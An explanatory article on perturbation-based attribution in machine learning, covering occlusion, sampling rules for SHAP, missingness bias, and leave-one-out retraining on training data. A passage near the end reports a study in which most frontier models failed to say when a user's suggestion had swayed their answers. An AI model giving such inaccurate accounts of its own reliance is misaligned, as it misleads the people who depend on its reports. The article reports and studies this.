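# Perturbation-based attribution: explaining a model by changing its inputs, training data or internal parts

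## What does it mean to explain a model by changing something and watching the output?

Perturbation-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a machine-learning model does. An investigator changes part of the input (such as a word in a prompt or a patch of a photograph), part of the training data, or part of the model's internal machinery, then runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. Several parts can also be changed together. A part gets a high score if removing it changes the output a lot, and zero if removing it makes no difference.

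Such a score is less than most people mean by an explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that score input features, uses "attribution" more narrowly than "explanation". Attribution means dividing a single prediction into contributions, one number per feature. Explanation also includes rules, illustrative examples and accounts of what would have had to differ for the answer to change. A prediction can also be divided among training examples or internal parts.

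### Models, outputs and elements

A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters by fitting the model to examples, such as labelled photographs or stretches of text. The trained model then turns each new input into an output. An input feature is any piece of the input that the investigator treats as a unit, such as a pixel, a word or a patient's age. The output often contains many numbers (a language model gives a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary), so the investigator follows a single number, the output measure. This might be the probability of the right answer, or the loss, a penalty that grows as predictions get worse. Work on language models often uses the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for one answer minus its raw score for a rival answer.

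A component is an internal part of the network, and the value it computes on a given input is its activation. Much of the work on components concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and blocks add their results to one running sum, the residual stream, that passes up through the stack. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the sum after layer ℓ as

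h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), with k running from 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the encoded input and Attn_k is the total output of the heads in layer k. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The addition is convenient for anyone who wants to perturb the network: to remove one head, strike out its term. But every later layer computes its own terms from the altered sum, so striking out one term usually changes others as well.

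The general word for whatever receives a score, be it a feature, a training example or a component, is an element.

### One quantity for all three settings

Let S be a set of elements, and let v(S), the subset output, be the output measure when only the elements in S remain in place. For input features, S is the set of words or patches the investigator keeps while replacing the rest with something neutral. For training data, S is the set of examples she trains a new model on, and v(S) is that model's result on a fixed test input. For components, S is the set of heads, neurons or layers she leaves working while she ablates the others, either by removing them or by replacing their activations with something meant to carry no relevant information. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents the three procedures together and calls them all ablation.

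When S contains everything, v(S) is the model's ordinary output. Ten elements have 1,024 subsets and thirty have more than a billion, so any practical method uses only a small selection of them.

This definition is difficult to apply because most models cannot run on part of an input. For example, a model built for six economic variables does not accept five. In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) handle this with a subset function, F(x_S), which gives a prediction from only the features in S. Its value must not depend on features outside S, and if it extends an existing model, it must agree with that model when S contains every feature. Many functions meet both conditions and can give different scores, so the investigator has to choose one.

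Retraining automatically meets the first condition, since the other examples have no influence on a model trained only on S. For components, whether the condition is met depends on the type of ablation. Setting an attention head's activation to zero meets it, but halving the activation does not.

The notation can also describe a circuit, a small set of connected components that researchers claim carries out a task. Barez and colleagues describe work that looks for minimal sets of heads and MLP blocks sufficient to reproduce some behaviour. In this notation, the goal is to find the smallest S whose v(S) stays close to v(all).

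### The three choices behind any such method

Covert and colleagues claim that three choices fully specify any explanation by removal: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the results as a score or a selection for each feature. They fit 26 published methods into this scheme and find that several are very similar. Occlusion blanks out one image patch at a time and records the change in the prediction. RISE also blanks out patches and measures the prediction, but it blanks out many at once and scores each patch by the average output over the runs that left it visible, so it differs from occlusion only in the summary. PredDiff differs from occlusion only in the removal, because instead of blanking out a feature it averages the prediction over values the feature might plausibly have had, given the rest of the input.

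The scheme was built for input features, but nothing in it stops there.

| Choice | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to remove | Overwrite with zeros, a blur or values from other inputs | Train again without the example | Set the activation to zero, or copy one in from another run |
| Which behaviour to measure | Probability of a label on one input; loss over a whole dataset | Prediction or loss on a test input | Logit difference; accuracy on a task |
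| How to summarise | Remove one at a time; average over many subsets; fit a weighted sum | The same | The same |

The bottom row is the same in each setting because the arithmetic that turns the subsets and their values v(S) into scores doesn't depend on what the elements are. The top row differs between settings. Overwriting a word requires one more run of the model, while removing a training example requires, in principle, training the model again.

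The simplest summary is the leave-one-out score, which is the output with everything in place minus the output with one element removed. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), the longer version of the same work, connects removal with John Stuart Mill's method of difference. In that method, one compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance and attributes any difference in the result to that circumstance.

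It is a sensible rule, and a very small example is enough to embarrass it. Take three elements, A, B and C. The output gains 6 if A or B is present (having both adds nothing further), and it gains 2 if C is present. With everything in place, v(all) = 8. Now remove each element in turn:

- Without A, B still supplies the 6, so the output stays at 8 and A scores 0.
- Without B, A supplies the 6, and B also scores 0.
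- Without C, the output falls to 6, and C scores 2.

The scores add up to 2, although the output is 8. Each score correctly measures what happens when that one element is removed. Together, however, they make C look like the most important element and A and B look useless, even though removing both A and B would reduce the output to 2. A and B could be two sentences in a prompt that give the same fact, two nearly identical training photographs, or two attention heads that perform the same function. The individual measurements therefore don't settle what A's score should be.

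### Where the three versions came from

Of the three versions, the one for data has the longest history. A few observations can dominate a fitted regression, so that, as Cook and Weisberg, in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, warn, the model may reflect the oddities of those cases more than the overall relationships. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed to find them by deletion: fit the regression on all n observations, fit it again without observation i, and measure how far the estimated coefficients move. Done naively this takes n + 1 regressions. Cook showed that the full fit already contains the answer,

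D_i = t_i² × r_i / p,

where p is the number of coefficients. The quantity t_i is the observation's residual (its distance from the fitted value) divided by that residual's standard error. The ratio r_i is the variance of the predicted value divided by the variance of the residual, and it is large when the observation's position gives it a heavy weight in the fit.

Cook tried the measure on yearly American employment figures for 1947 to 1962, with six economic variables as predictors. The year 1956 had the largest t, at 1.83, but its r was only 0.49 and its D was 0.23. The most influential year was 1951, with a t of 1.64, an r of 1.60 and a D of 0.61. Deleting it would move the estimate to the edge of a 35% confidence region, yet neither t nor r alone would have identified it. Cook notes that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean conflict. He also gave a version of the measure that compares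 the regression's prediction at one chosen point with and without observation i. The same comparison for a neural network's prediction on a test input is leave-one-out data attribution, although no exact shortcut like Cook's is available in general.

Occlusion came from computer vision. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, asked whether an image classifier identifies the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a photograph of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

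In a photograph of a car, the strongest internal response in the fifth layer was to text on the bodywork, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel. Part of an image can therefore produce a strong internal response without deciding the classification, so it is useful to perturb the input as well as inspect activity. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model does locate objects. The three photographs they show illustrate that conclusion but don't establish how often it holds.

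The method for components comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Vig and colleagues brought it to language models in 2020, with the input as the cause, the output as the effect and a component as the intermediate step. Cook's method and Zeiler and Fergus's remove something from an intact starting point, whereas this one restores one part of a corrupted run. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as three runs. For example, to find which heads help a model complete "The capital of France is", an investigator uses that sentence for the clean run and changes the input for the corrupted run, say by replacing France with Italy. The third run repeats the corrupted one but restores one head's activation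 to its clean value. The head's score is the amount by which "Paris" recovers.

### One method or three?

Zhang and colleagues argue that these three lines of work differ much more in perspective than in technique. Feature attribution developed in explainable AI, data attribution in data-centric AI, and component attribution in mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings. Each field has its own vocabulary, but Zhang and colleagues see researchers in all three as looking for a function that scores elements for a given output, and building it from the same few techniques.

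Feature, data and component attribution share three techniques. The first is direct perturbation, which means occluding a feature, retraining without a training example, or swapping a component's activations. Researchers in all three fields also use the Shapley value, which averages an element's effect over the orders in which the elements could be added. The second technique uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. Gradients with respect to pixels score features, influence functions estimate the effect of retraining, and attribution patching estimates the effect of swapping an activation. The third is linear approximation, which fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour and uses the weights as scores. LIME does this for features, Datamodels for training examples and COAR for components.

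I̶t is a useful map, but the borders are soft.

The linear methods also use perturbation, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for LIME and Datamodels. LIME removes features and Datamodels retrains on subsets before fitting a linear model. In the scheme of Covert and colleagues, a weighted sum is one option for the third choice, the summary, rather than an alternative to removal. They also describe gradients as the result of infinitesimal perturbations. If that is right, almost all of these methods are forms of perturbation, which weakens the three-way division but means the methods have more in common.

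An algorithm that works in all three settings is better evidence than any classification. *ProxySPEX* (2025) presents one that searches for combinations of elements that jointly affect the output. The paper applies it to input features, to training images from the CIFAR-10 photograph collection, and to the attention heads of a language model answering exam questions.

The further claim, that researchers would gain from treating the fields as one, is harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues point to gaps in their classification. For instance, several game-theoretic alternatives to the Shapley value exist for features, but they list only one for data and none for components. These gaps suggest possible research, but a gap may exist because nobody has needed the missing method.

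They also present the opposing view, that the three areas have benefited from developing independently and will continue to. Each area has different purposes and different competing methods. Someone choosing training data wants to compare data attribution with other ways of selecting a small, representative dataset, and someone shrinking a network wants to compare component attribution with other ways of pruning. Knowing that the same formula also scores pixels doesn't help either of them much.

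Barez and colleagues draw the boundary on different grounds. They define mechanistic interpretability as work that must engage with a model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. This excludes input attribution, which identifies which inputs matter without examining the computation between input and output, and data attribution, which credits behaviour entirely to the training data. Methods on either side of the boundary can still share a technique, because the boundary depends on the question a researcher wants answered, not on the arithmetic. The same survey covers data attribution anyway, partly because researchers now use internal analysis to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from and data attribution to check it.

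Some recent work combines these questions. *ExPLAIND* covers components, training data and the course of training in one framework, though it uses gradients. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces particular internal units to the training examples that gave rise to them, then tests the result by intervening on the training data and observing whether the circuit still forms as before. In this case the elements are training examples, and the thing to explain is a component instead of the model's answer.

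## What takes the place of a removed input feature?

Most models cannot run on an input with a part missing. Convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers, slide small filters across the picture and need an unbroken grid, as *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) explains. To remove a feature, an investigator therefore has to overwrite it with something else, called the replacement value. The feature's score then reflects both the loss of the feature and the addition of the replacement.

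### Occlusion, step by step

The grey-square method of Zeiler and Fergus is the simplest example. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the movement of the square, and an appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes the bookkeeping. Together they give this procedure:

1. Run the model on the intact image and record its score for one class, such as "tiger cat".
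2. Cover a square in the top left corner and run the model again.
3. Subtract the new score from the original one, and store the difference at the square's location.
4. Move the square by a fixed step, left to right and top to bottom, and repeat.
5. Colour each location by its stored difference to get a heat map.

In a 224 × 224 pixel image, a 35-pixel square moved in steps of 7 pixels has 28 positions in each direction, so the map takes 784 runs plus the original one. A large positive difference marks a region that supports the class. A negative difference means the score rose when the square covered the region, which can happen if a dog next to the cat was raising the score of another label.

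The size of the square changes the map. A small square may cover an ear but leave much of the cat visible, while a large one can't isolate which part of the cat mattered. *Grad-CAM* compares six sizes from 10 to 90 pixels and chooses 35 because the map looks both sharp and smooth, but neither quality is evidence of accuracy.

Researchers can record changes in a network's internal activations instead of a class score. Zeiler and Fergus also covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and checked whether the activations changed in the same way each time. In the fifth layer, their measure of inconsistency was 0.067 to 0.079 for the eyes and nose, compared with 0.107 for random patches. By the seventh layer, the gap had almost closed (0.068 to 0.069, compared with 0.073). They took the fifth-layer result as a sign that the network matches corresponding parts of different faces,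 though five photographs are weak evidence.

### What else can go in the gap

Many methods replace a removed feature with zero. The meaning of zero depends on how the investigator prepares the data. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every picture, so zero in their network stands for an average pixel, not a black one. Black is still a popular replacement. Jain and colleagues trace its appeal to the idea that inputs near zero are neutral. This is true of a plain weighted sum, where a zero input contributes nothing, but not necessarily of a deep network with constant terms. Also, parts of a brain scan are already black, so covering them with black changes nothing and they score exactly zero, however much the classifier relies on them.

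Replacing a feature with its average can create a value that no real example has. In a table where 1 means smoker and 0 means non-smoker, for instance, the mean might be 0.3. Blurring an image removes fine detail but keeps coarse colour, so a blurred meadow is still green and the model may still classify it as grass. Random pixels avoid using a single colour, but they create a texture that no photograph contains.

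For text, the investigator can replace words with a mask token, a reserved symbol that marks missing text, or delete them. A mask token works best if the model was trained with it. Jain and colleagues call removing words easy, whereas Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, list it among the removals that are often infeasible. Both views are partly right, because a language model can process the shorter text, but the later words move to new positions, and what remains may be ungrammatical or mean something else. Deleting "not" from "not harmful", for example, reverses the meaning.

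A more elaborate option is generated infill, where a second model fills the gap with plausible content. The result looks more like an ordinary photograph, but the infill model can introduce artefacts. It can also replace the removed feature with another of the same kind. If an investigator hides a dog's face and the infill model generates another dog's face, the classifier still outputs "dog" and the face gets an importance score close to zero. Whether that score is a mistake depends on what she wanted to know, and the same question arises when the replacements come from real data.

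### Drawing the missing values from data

Instead of choosing one replacement, the investigator can try many and average the outputs. Let S be the features she keeps and x_S their values in the input she wants to explain. Let X_R be the values of the remaining features, which she draws from data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare two rules for drawing them. The first draws them independently of the kept features:

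v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ],

where f is the model and E means the average over the draws. In practice, she takes another row of the dataset, copies its values for the missing features into the row under study, runs the model, and repeats this for many rows. The copied values still fit with one another, because they come from the same row, but they may not fit with the kept ones.

The second rule draws them conditionally on the kept features:

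v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ].

Here she averages only over cases in which the kept features have the values they have in x.

A small model shows how much the rules can differ. Let f(x1, x2) = x1, so the model ignores x2. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, with both +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The input to explain is (1, 1).

| Features kept | v(S), independent draws | v(S), conditional draws |
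|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules give different results only in the third row. With x2 fixed at 1, independent draws set x1 to +1 and −1 equally often, so the average is 0. Conditional draws use only cases where x2 is 1, and in all of those x1 is also 1.

That single entry changes the scores. With independent draws, the leave-one-out scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. With conditional draws, both scores are 0 because each feature can be recovered from the other. As a result, x1 appears not to matter, although it is the only feature the model uses. The Shapley values, averaged over the two possible orders, are 1 and 0 with independent draws and ½ each with conditional draws.

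### Which rule is right?

The dispute arose over SHAP, a widely used method for scoring features. Its inventors, Lundberg and Lee, defined it with conditional draws but approximated these with independent draws, assuming that the features were unrelated. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent draws give the right quantity, and that trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates makes it worse.

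Their reasoning is causal. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the things they describe affect each other in the world. Among real loan applicants, a high income makes a wealthy postcode more likely, so each is evidence about the other. But entering a higher income into the model doesn't change the postcode field. To find out how the model uses income, one should therefore change only the income, as independent draws do. Conditional draws can give credit to a feature that the model never uses, like x2 above.

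Covert and colleagues, two of whom are SHAP's inventors, argue instead for conditional sampling. They say it is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, and that under certain conditions the scores can be read as amounts of information. In the example, a score of zero for x2 would hide the fact that anyone who knows x2 is 1 can predict the output with certainty.

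Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of redlining, in which a lender uses an apparently harmless feature as a stand-in for one it ought not to use. An auditor who checks only which features the model uses may find nothing wrong, but conditional scores can give credit to the sensitive feature because it is correlated with the stand-in.

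Kumar and colleagues nevertheless call the choice a catch-22. Conditional draws require knowing how every possible set of missing features depends on the rest, which means 2^d distributions for d features. These distributions have to be estimated, so the scores also depend on a second model, one of the data. The scores depend on which features the investigator lists, too. Adding a third feature, x3, that always equals the other two lowers the conditional Shapley value of x1 in the example from ½ to ⅓, although the model hasn't changed. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore get different scores just because they list different features.

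Independent draws have the opposite weakness of producing off-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the data. Suppose a dataset contains x1, x2 and their product x3. Replacing x3 alone might give the row (2, 3, −1), although every training row with x1 = 2 and x2 = 3 has x3 = 6. The model was never trained on rows like this, yet its output for them affects the score. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic combinations that a version of SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

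*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, which uses knowledge of how the features causally influence one another. It credits a feature with its total effect on the prediction and splits that effect into a direct part and a part that passes through other features. Someone has to supply the causal knowledge, and the scores are only as reliable as that knowledge.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen and colleagues, 2020) names the underlying choice in its title. The model g(x1, x2) = x2 makes the same predictions as f on every input that occurs. Independent draws give the two models opposite scores, while conditional draws give them identical ones. The difference between f and g matters if you want to debug a model or predict what happens when someone edits an input, and in those cases Janzing and colleagues are right, but it matters little if you want to know what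 a feature reveals about a decision. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) treats the distribution of the features as one of two dimensions along which methods differ. The other is how far a method accounts for interactions between features.

### When the replacement decides the answer

Off-distribution inputs are a practical problem for images as well as a philosophical one. Jain and colleagues blacked out small squares of photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. When randomly placed squares covered half of each picture, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The model classified a partly covered flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which the pattern of black squares resembles. The researchers call it missingness bias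 when a model responds to the pattern of the removal instead of to what is left of the picture.

The bias can dominate the scores. When Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant squares of an image first, predictions still changed quickly. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, most of the network's new predictions had little to do with the original one. They then tested LIME, which scores regions of an image by masking many of them at once. They ran it with eight different masking colours, and for ResNet-50, the top-scoring regions under one colour agreed with those under another hardly more than randomly selected regions would have.

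Their remedy was to use a model that can accept an image with parts missing. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and treats each as a token labelled with its position, so the investigator can drop a patch's token without replacing it. The predictions then stayed spread across the classes, and the prediction for an individual image usually stayed the same even when large parts of it were removed. LIME's scores no longer varied with the masking colour, but only because no colour was used, so this does not show that the scores were right. The main comparison also changes both the network and the removal method, and Jain and colleagues note that vision transformers tolerate occlusion better anyway.

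Another option is to train the model on masked images. ResNet-50 changed its answers much less often after training with half the patches blacked out, but the resulting explanation describes a different network from the original.

Sridhar and colleagues asked whether a repair that takes much less computation would be enough. They used a vision transformer on three medical image datasets, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two datasets of medical exam questions, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on three datasets of medical tables. In one example, the vision transformer correctly finds a brain tumour but answers "healthy" after irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible.

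To measure the bias, they compared how often a model predicts each class on masked and on intact inputs. If p_c is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of masked ones, then

bias = Σ q_c × log(q_c / p_c), summed over the classes.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the shares match. If the model classifies half of the intact scans as "tumour" and half as "healthy", but classifies 80% of masked scans as healthy, the bias is about 0.19 (with natural logarithms).

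The correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its raw class scores z to Wz + b. For m classes, W is an m × m matrix and b is a list of m numbers, so a two-class problem needs only six numbers in total. Sridhar and colleagues fit W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input agrees with the original prediction on the intact input. The bias varies with how much is missing, so they recommend fitting a separate correction for each level of masking. The fitting problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

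On one of the image datasets, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.0088. Using the average colour instead of black reduced it only to 0.097, and changing the transformer to ignore the masked patches, as Jain and colleagues had recommended, only to 0.150. On one of the tabular datasets, MCal reduced the bias from 0.102 to 0.00002, whereas XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values raised it to 0.213. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the class scores by one number, left it at 0.102, as expected, since it can't change which class comes first. Retraining on masked inputs gave the best result on the brain scans, at 0.00067, but left a bias of 0.170 and 0.152 on the two sets of exam questions.

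These are large reductions in the measured bias, but the measure has two weaknesses. It uses only totals, so a model could change its answer on every scan and still score zero if the changes cancelled out. It also counts some reasonable behaviour as bias, because "healthy" is a fair answer once a mask covers the tumour. MCal's training has the same problem, because its target is the original answer even when the evidence for that answer has been removed. Whether the feature scores improve matters more. Sridhar and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP scores do improve, judged by whether the top-ranked features alone sustain the model's confidence, but they show this only for the brain scans. The improved scores also describe the model with its correction attached, rather than the original model.

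MCal needs the model's raw class scores, which some commercial language models do not provide. It can also overfit when there are many classes, and a language model has one for every entry in its vocabulary.

### Removing part of a prompt

With language models, the investigator often wants to know whether a whole piece of the prompt mattered, such as a retrieved document or the user's own guess at the answer. Such pieces are easier to remove. A question without the user's guess is still an ordinary prompt, so she can delete the guess and put nothing in its place.

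The difficulty lies in the output, because a language model usually picks its words at random in proportion to their probabilities and can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose it answers "Paris" 60% of the time whether or not the user suggests Paris. An investigator who runs the prompt once with the suggestion and once without will get "Paris" only with the suggestion 24% of the time, and will wrongly conclude that the suggestion made the difference. If she instead takes four answers without the suggestion, and credits the suggestion only when the answer with it is "Paris" and at most one of the four is, she will make this mistake about 11% of the time. For a model that answers "Paris" 80% of the time, the error rate falls from 16% to 2%.

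*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can report what they relied on. For each piece of information, the researchers take one answer with it in the prompt and four without it. The piece counts as influential if the model gives the answer it points to when the piece is present, and at most one of the four answers without it matches. It counts as non-influential if the model doesn't give that answer when the piece is present, or if at least three of the four answers without it match anyway. The researchers don't score cases where the four answers split evenly, which make up 1 to 6% of the total.

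Two of their trivia questions show why a model's agreement with a suggestion isn't enough to show that the suggestion influenced it. In one, a user suggests that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*, and the model agrees. When asked four times without the suggestion, it answers "Bobby Ewing" every time, so the suggestion was influential. In the other, a user suggests that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses, and the model agrees, but it also answers 32 all four times without the suggestion.

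To check whether one answer with the suggestion is enough, Zhou and colleagues sampled eight answers with it and eight without it for a smaller set of questions. For cases labelled influential, adding the suggestion raised the share of answers that adopted it by 0.82 on average before any training. For cases labelled non-influential, the rise was 0.07 to 0.09. The labels therefore match the measured effects well on average. Some errors come from the language model used to compare answers, which did not always match "rain" with "raindrops".

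Eleven frontier models were asked to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information that the answer depended on. On 1,708 questions with user suggestions, nine models named the suggestion in only 1 to 31% of the cases where it influenced the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10%. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of such cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it made no difference, so its statements gave little information about whether the suggestion mattered. A model's own account is therefore a poor substitute for changing the input and running the prompt again.

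The removal results can, however, serve as training data. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on the models' own answers, changing only the final line of each answer to match the removal results. They scored each model by averaging the share of influential pieces it named and the share of non-influential pieces it left out. Guessing scores 0.50. On the 1,708 questions, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.53 to 0.79, while the best frontier model reached 0.66. The skill transferred only in part. Training on user suggestions alone made Qwen3-8B worse at reporting its reliance on search results, lowering its score on a smaller test set from 0.72 to 0.53.

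The test also defines influence narrowly. It counts a document as non-influential if the document strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway, or if the model responds by correcting the document. The label also doesn't establish what happened in a particular answer, because it is based on what the model usually does. In one case, the model gave the right answer three times out of four without a search result, but in the response being tested, its written reasoning showed that it did not recognise the key phrase and relied on what the search had returned.

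## How is the effect of removing training data measured?

To measure the effect of a training example, an investigator deletes it, trains a new model on the remaining data, and compares its output on a test input with the original model's. She doesn't need a replacement value for the deleted example. But training is random. A random-number generator sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Part of any difference she records might have appeared even if she had removed nothing.

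### Leave-one-out retraining

The seed is the number that starts the generator, and it fixes these random choices. Let v_s(all) be the output measure on the test input after training with seed s on all the data, and let v_s(all − i) be the same measure after training without example i. Averaged over K seeds, the leave-one-out score is

LOO_i = (1/K) × Σ [v_s(all) − v_s(all − i)], with s running from 1 to K.

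If the output measure is the probability of the right answer, a positive score means the example helped. If it is a loss, a helpful example gets a negative score, so researchers often reverse the subtraction.

Investigators average over runs because one example among thousands usually has a small effect. Suppose the loss on a test passage varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and removing a certain example raises it by 0.001. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.028, which is 28 times the effect. Reducing the standard error to half the effect would take 3,200 pairs of runs. Using the same seed for both runs in a pair reduces this number because much of the randomness cancels. If the paired losses have a correlation of 0.99, 32 pairs are enough.

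These numbers are invented, but the problem is common. In *A Bayesian Approach to Analysing Training Data Attribution in Deep Learning*, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) treated each score as a random variable. They found that noise from the starting parameters and the grouping of examples was often larger than the influence of a single example, and that an example rarely had a consistent effect.

### Many models on random subsets

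Retraining many times for each example is impractical for a large dataset. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) used the same training runs to score every example. They trained thousands of image classifiers, each on a random 70% of the data, and scored each example by comparing the models trained on it with those trained without it.

Feldman and Zhang estimated two quantities by comparing models trained with and without a given example. The memorisation score of a training example is the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on it, minus the probability when it is left out of training. A photograph of a cat with the label "lorry" might score 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, because a model is unlikely to give that label unless it has memorised it. The influence score is the same difference calculated for a test image, so it measures how much the training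 example helps the model label a different picture. Feldman and Zhang found that removing the most memorised examples reduced test accuracy more than removing the same number at random, which suggests that some memorisation is useful.

Of 2,000 models, about 1,400 are trained on any given example and 600 aren't. The standard error of the difference between the two groups can be as high as 2.4 percentage points, so the method can miss effects smaller than about 5 points. It is good at finding unusual images and near-copies, but not at ranking thousands of ordinary examples with tiny effects.

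Using random subsets also changes the quantity being estimated, because other elements may be missing along with the one being tested. In the earlier example of three elements, A and B each supply the same 6 points, so A's leave-one-out score is 0. If B is missing from 30% of the subsets, A adds 6 points in those subsets and none in the rest, for an average effect of 1.8. The results of Data Shapley and datamodels, two methods for combining many such runs, also depend on which subsets the investigator uses.

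### A direct test with 2,550 runs

Retraining is mostly useful today as a check on estimates that take less computation. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) used it in *LoRIF* to test their own method and an earlier one, LoGRA, which both estimate the effect of removal from gradients. They trained GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 1,024 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Before computing any scores, they randomly chose 50 passages to remove. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each left out a different one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 runs.

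Runs with the same seed started with the same parameters and used the examples in the same order in each of three passes through the data. Their batches, the small groups of examples used for each update, were also the same. Removing a passage shrank its batch from eight passages to seven but didn't change the later batches. If the next passage had moved up to fill the gap, every later batch would have changed too. The researchers also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and used deterministic calculations. The first difference between paired runs therefore came from the missing passage.

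They then measured the loss on 487 separate test passages and averaged each removal's effect over the seeds. For each test passage, they compared the order of the 50 measured effects with the order each method predicted, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% confidence interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377), with the intervals calculated by resampling the test passages.

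So both methods partly predict the effects of removal, but a good deal of the order remains unexplained. It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the methods, because the measured effects still contain some noise after 50 seeds, and even a perfect method could not predict that noise. Ranking the removals separately on two halves of the seeds would show how repeatable the measured order is. The confidence intervals don't show this, because they reflect only the choice of test passages. Choosing the removals at random also makes the test demanding, since most of the 50 passages presumably had little effect on any given test passage.

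### When the spread is part of the question

Averaging over seeds treats the variation between training runs as noise. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, instead study how the whole distribution of outputs across runs depends on the training data. Removing an example can change the distribution's average, its spread or both.

Suppose every model trained on the full data gives the right answer a probability close to 0.7. When models are trained without one example, half give the right answer a probability of 0.5 and the other half 0.9. The average is still 0.7, so the leave-one-out score is zero, even though the example made the result of training predictable. That predictability matters to anyone who plans to train only one model.

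In the distributional view, the average effect over runs describes a training procedure, but someone with a complaint about a particular model may want to know what the example did in the run that produced it. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, describes a line of work that ties attribution to a single training run, in which the same example could have had a different effect if it had appeared earlier or later. Neither approach is more correct, but the average is more useful for choosing a dataset, and the single-run effect is more useful for investigating an incident.

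### Three choices that define influence

Two methods can also disagree when there is no randomness at all. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that researchers too often blame such disagreements on poor approximation, when the methods may be estimating different things. In their account, an influence score has no definite meaning until the investigator has specified three things:

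- the behaviour she measures, such as the loss or a logit;
- the intervention on the example, such as removing it or giving it extra weight;
- the training process that follows, such as a single update or complete retraining.

The first two also arise for input features, but the third is specific to training data, because changing the data has no effect until some training takes place.

To separate the two sources of disagreement, the researchers used a model simple enough for near-exact calculation, a logistic regression that sorts small pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset into ten classes. Its regularised loss has a single lowest point, so training always leads to the same solution. They ranked 1,000 training examples by influence on each of 1,000 test pictures, then changed one of the three choices at a time. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of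 pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

| Choice changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and lead over the strongest rival class | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit of the correct class | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 |
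| Training process | One update and five updates | 0.957 |
| Training process | One update and re-optimisation | 0.043 |

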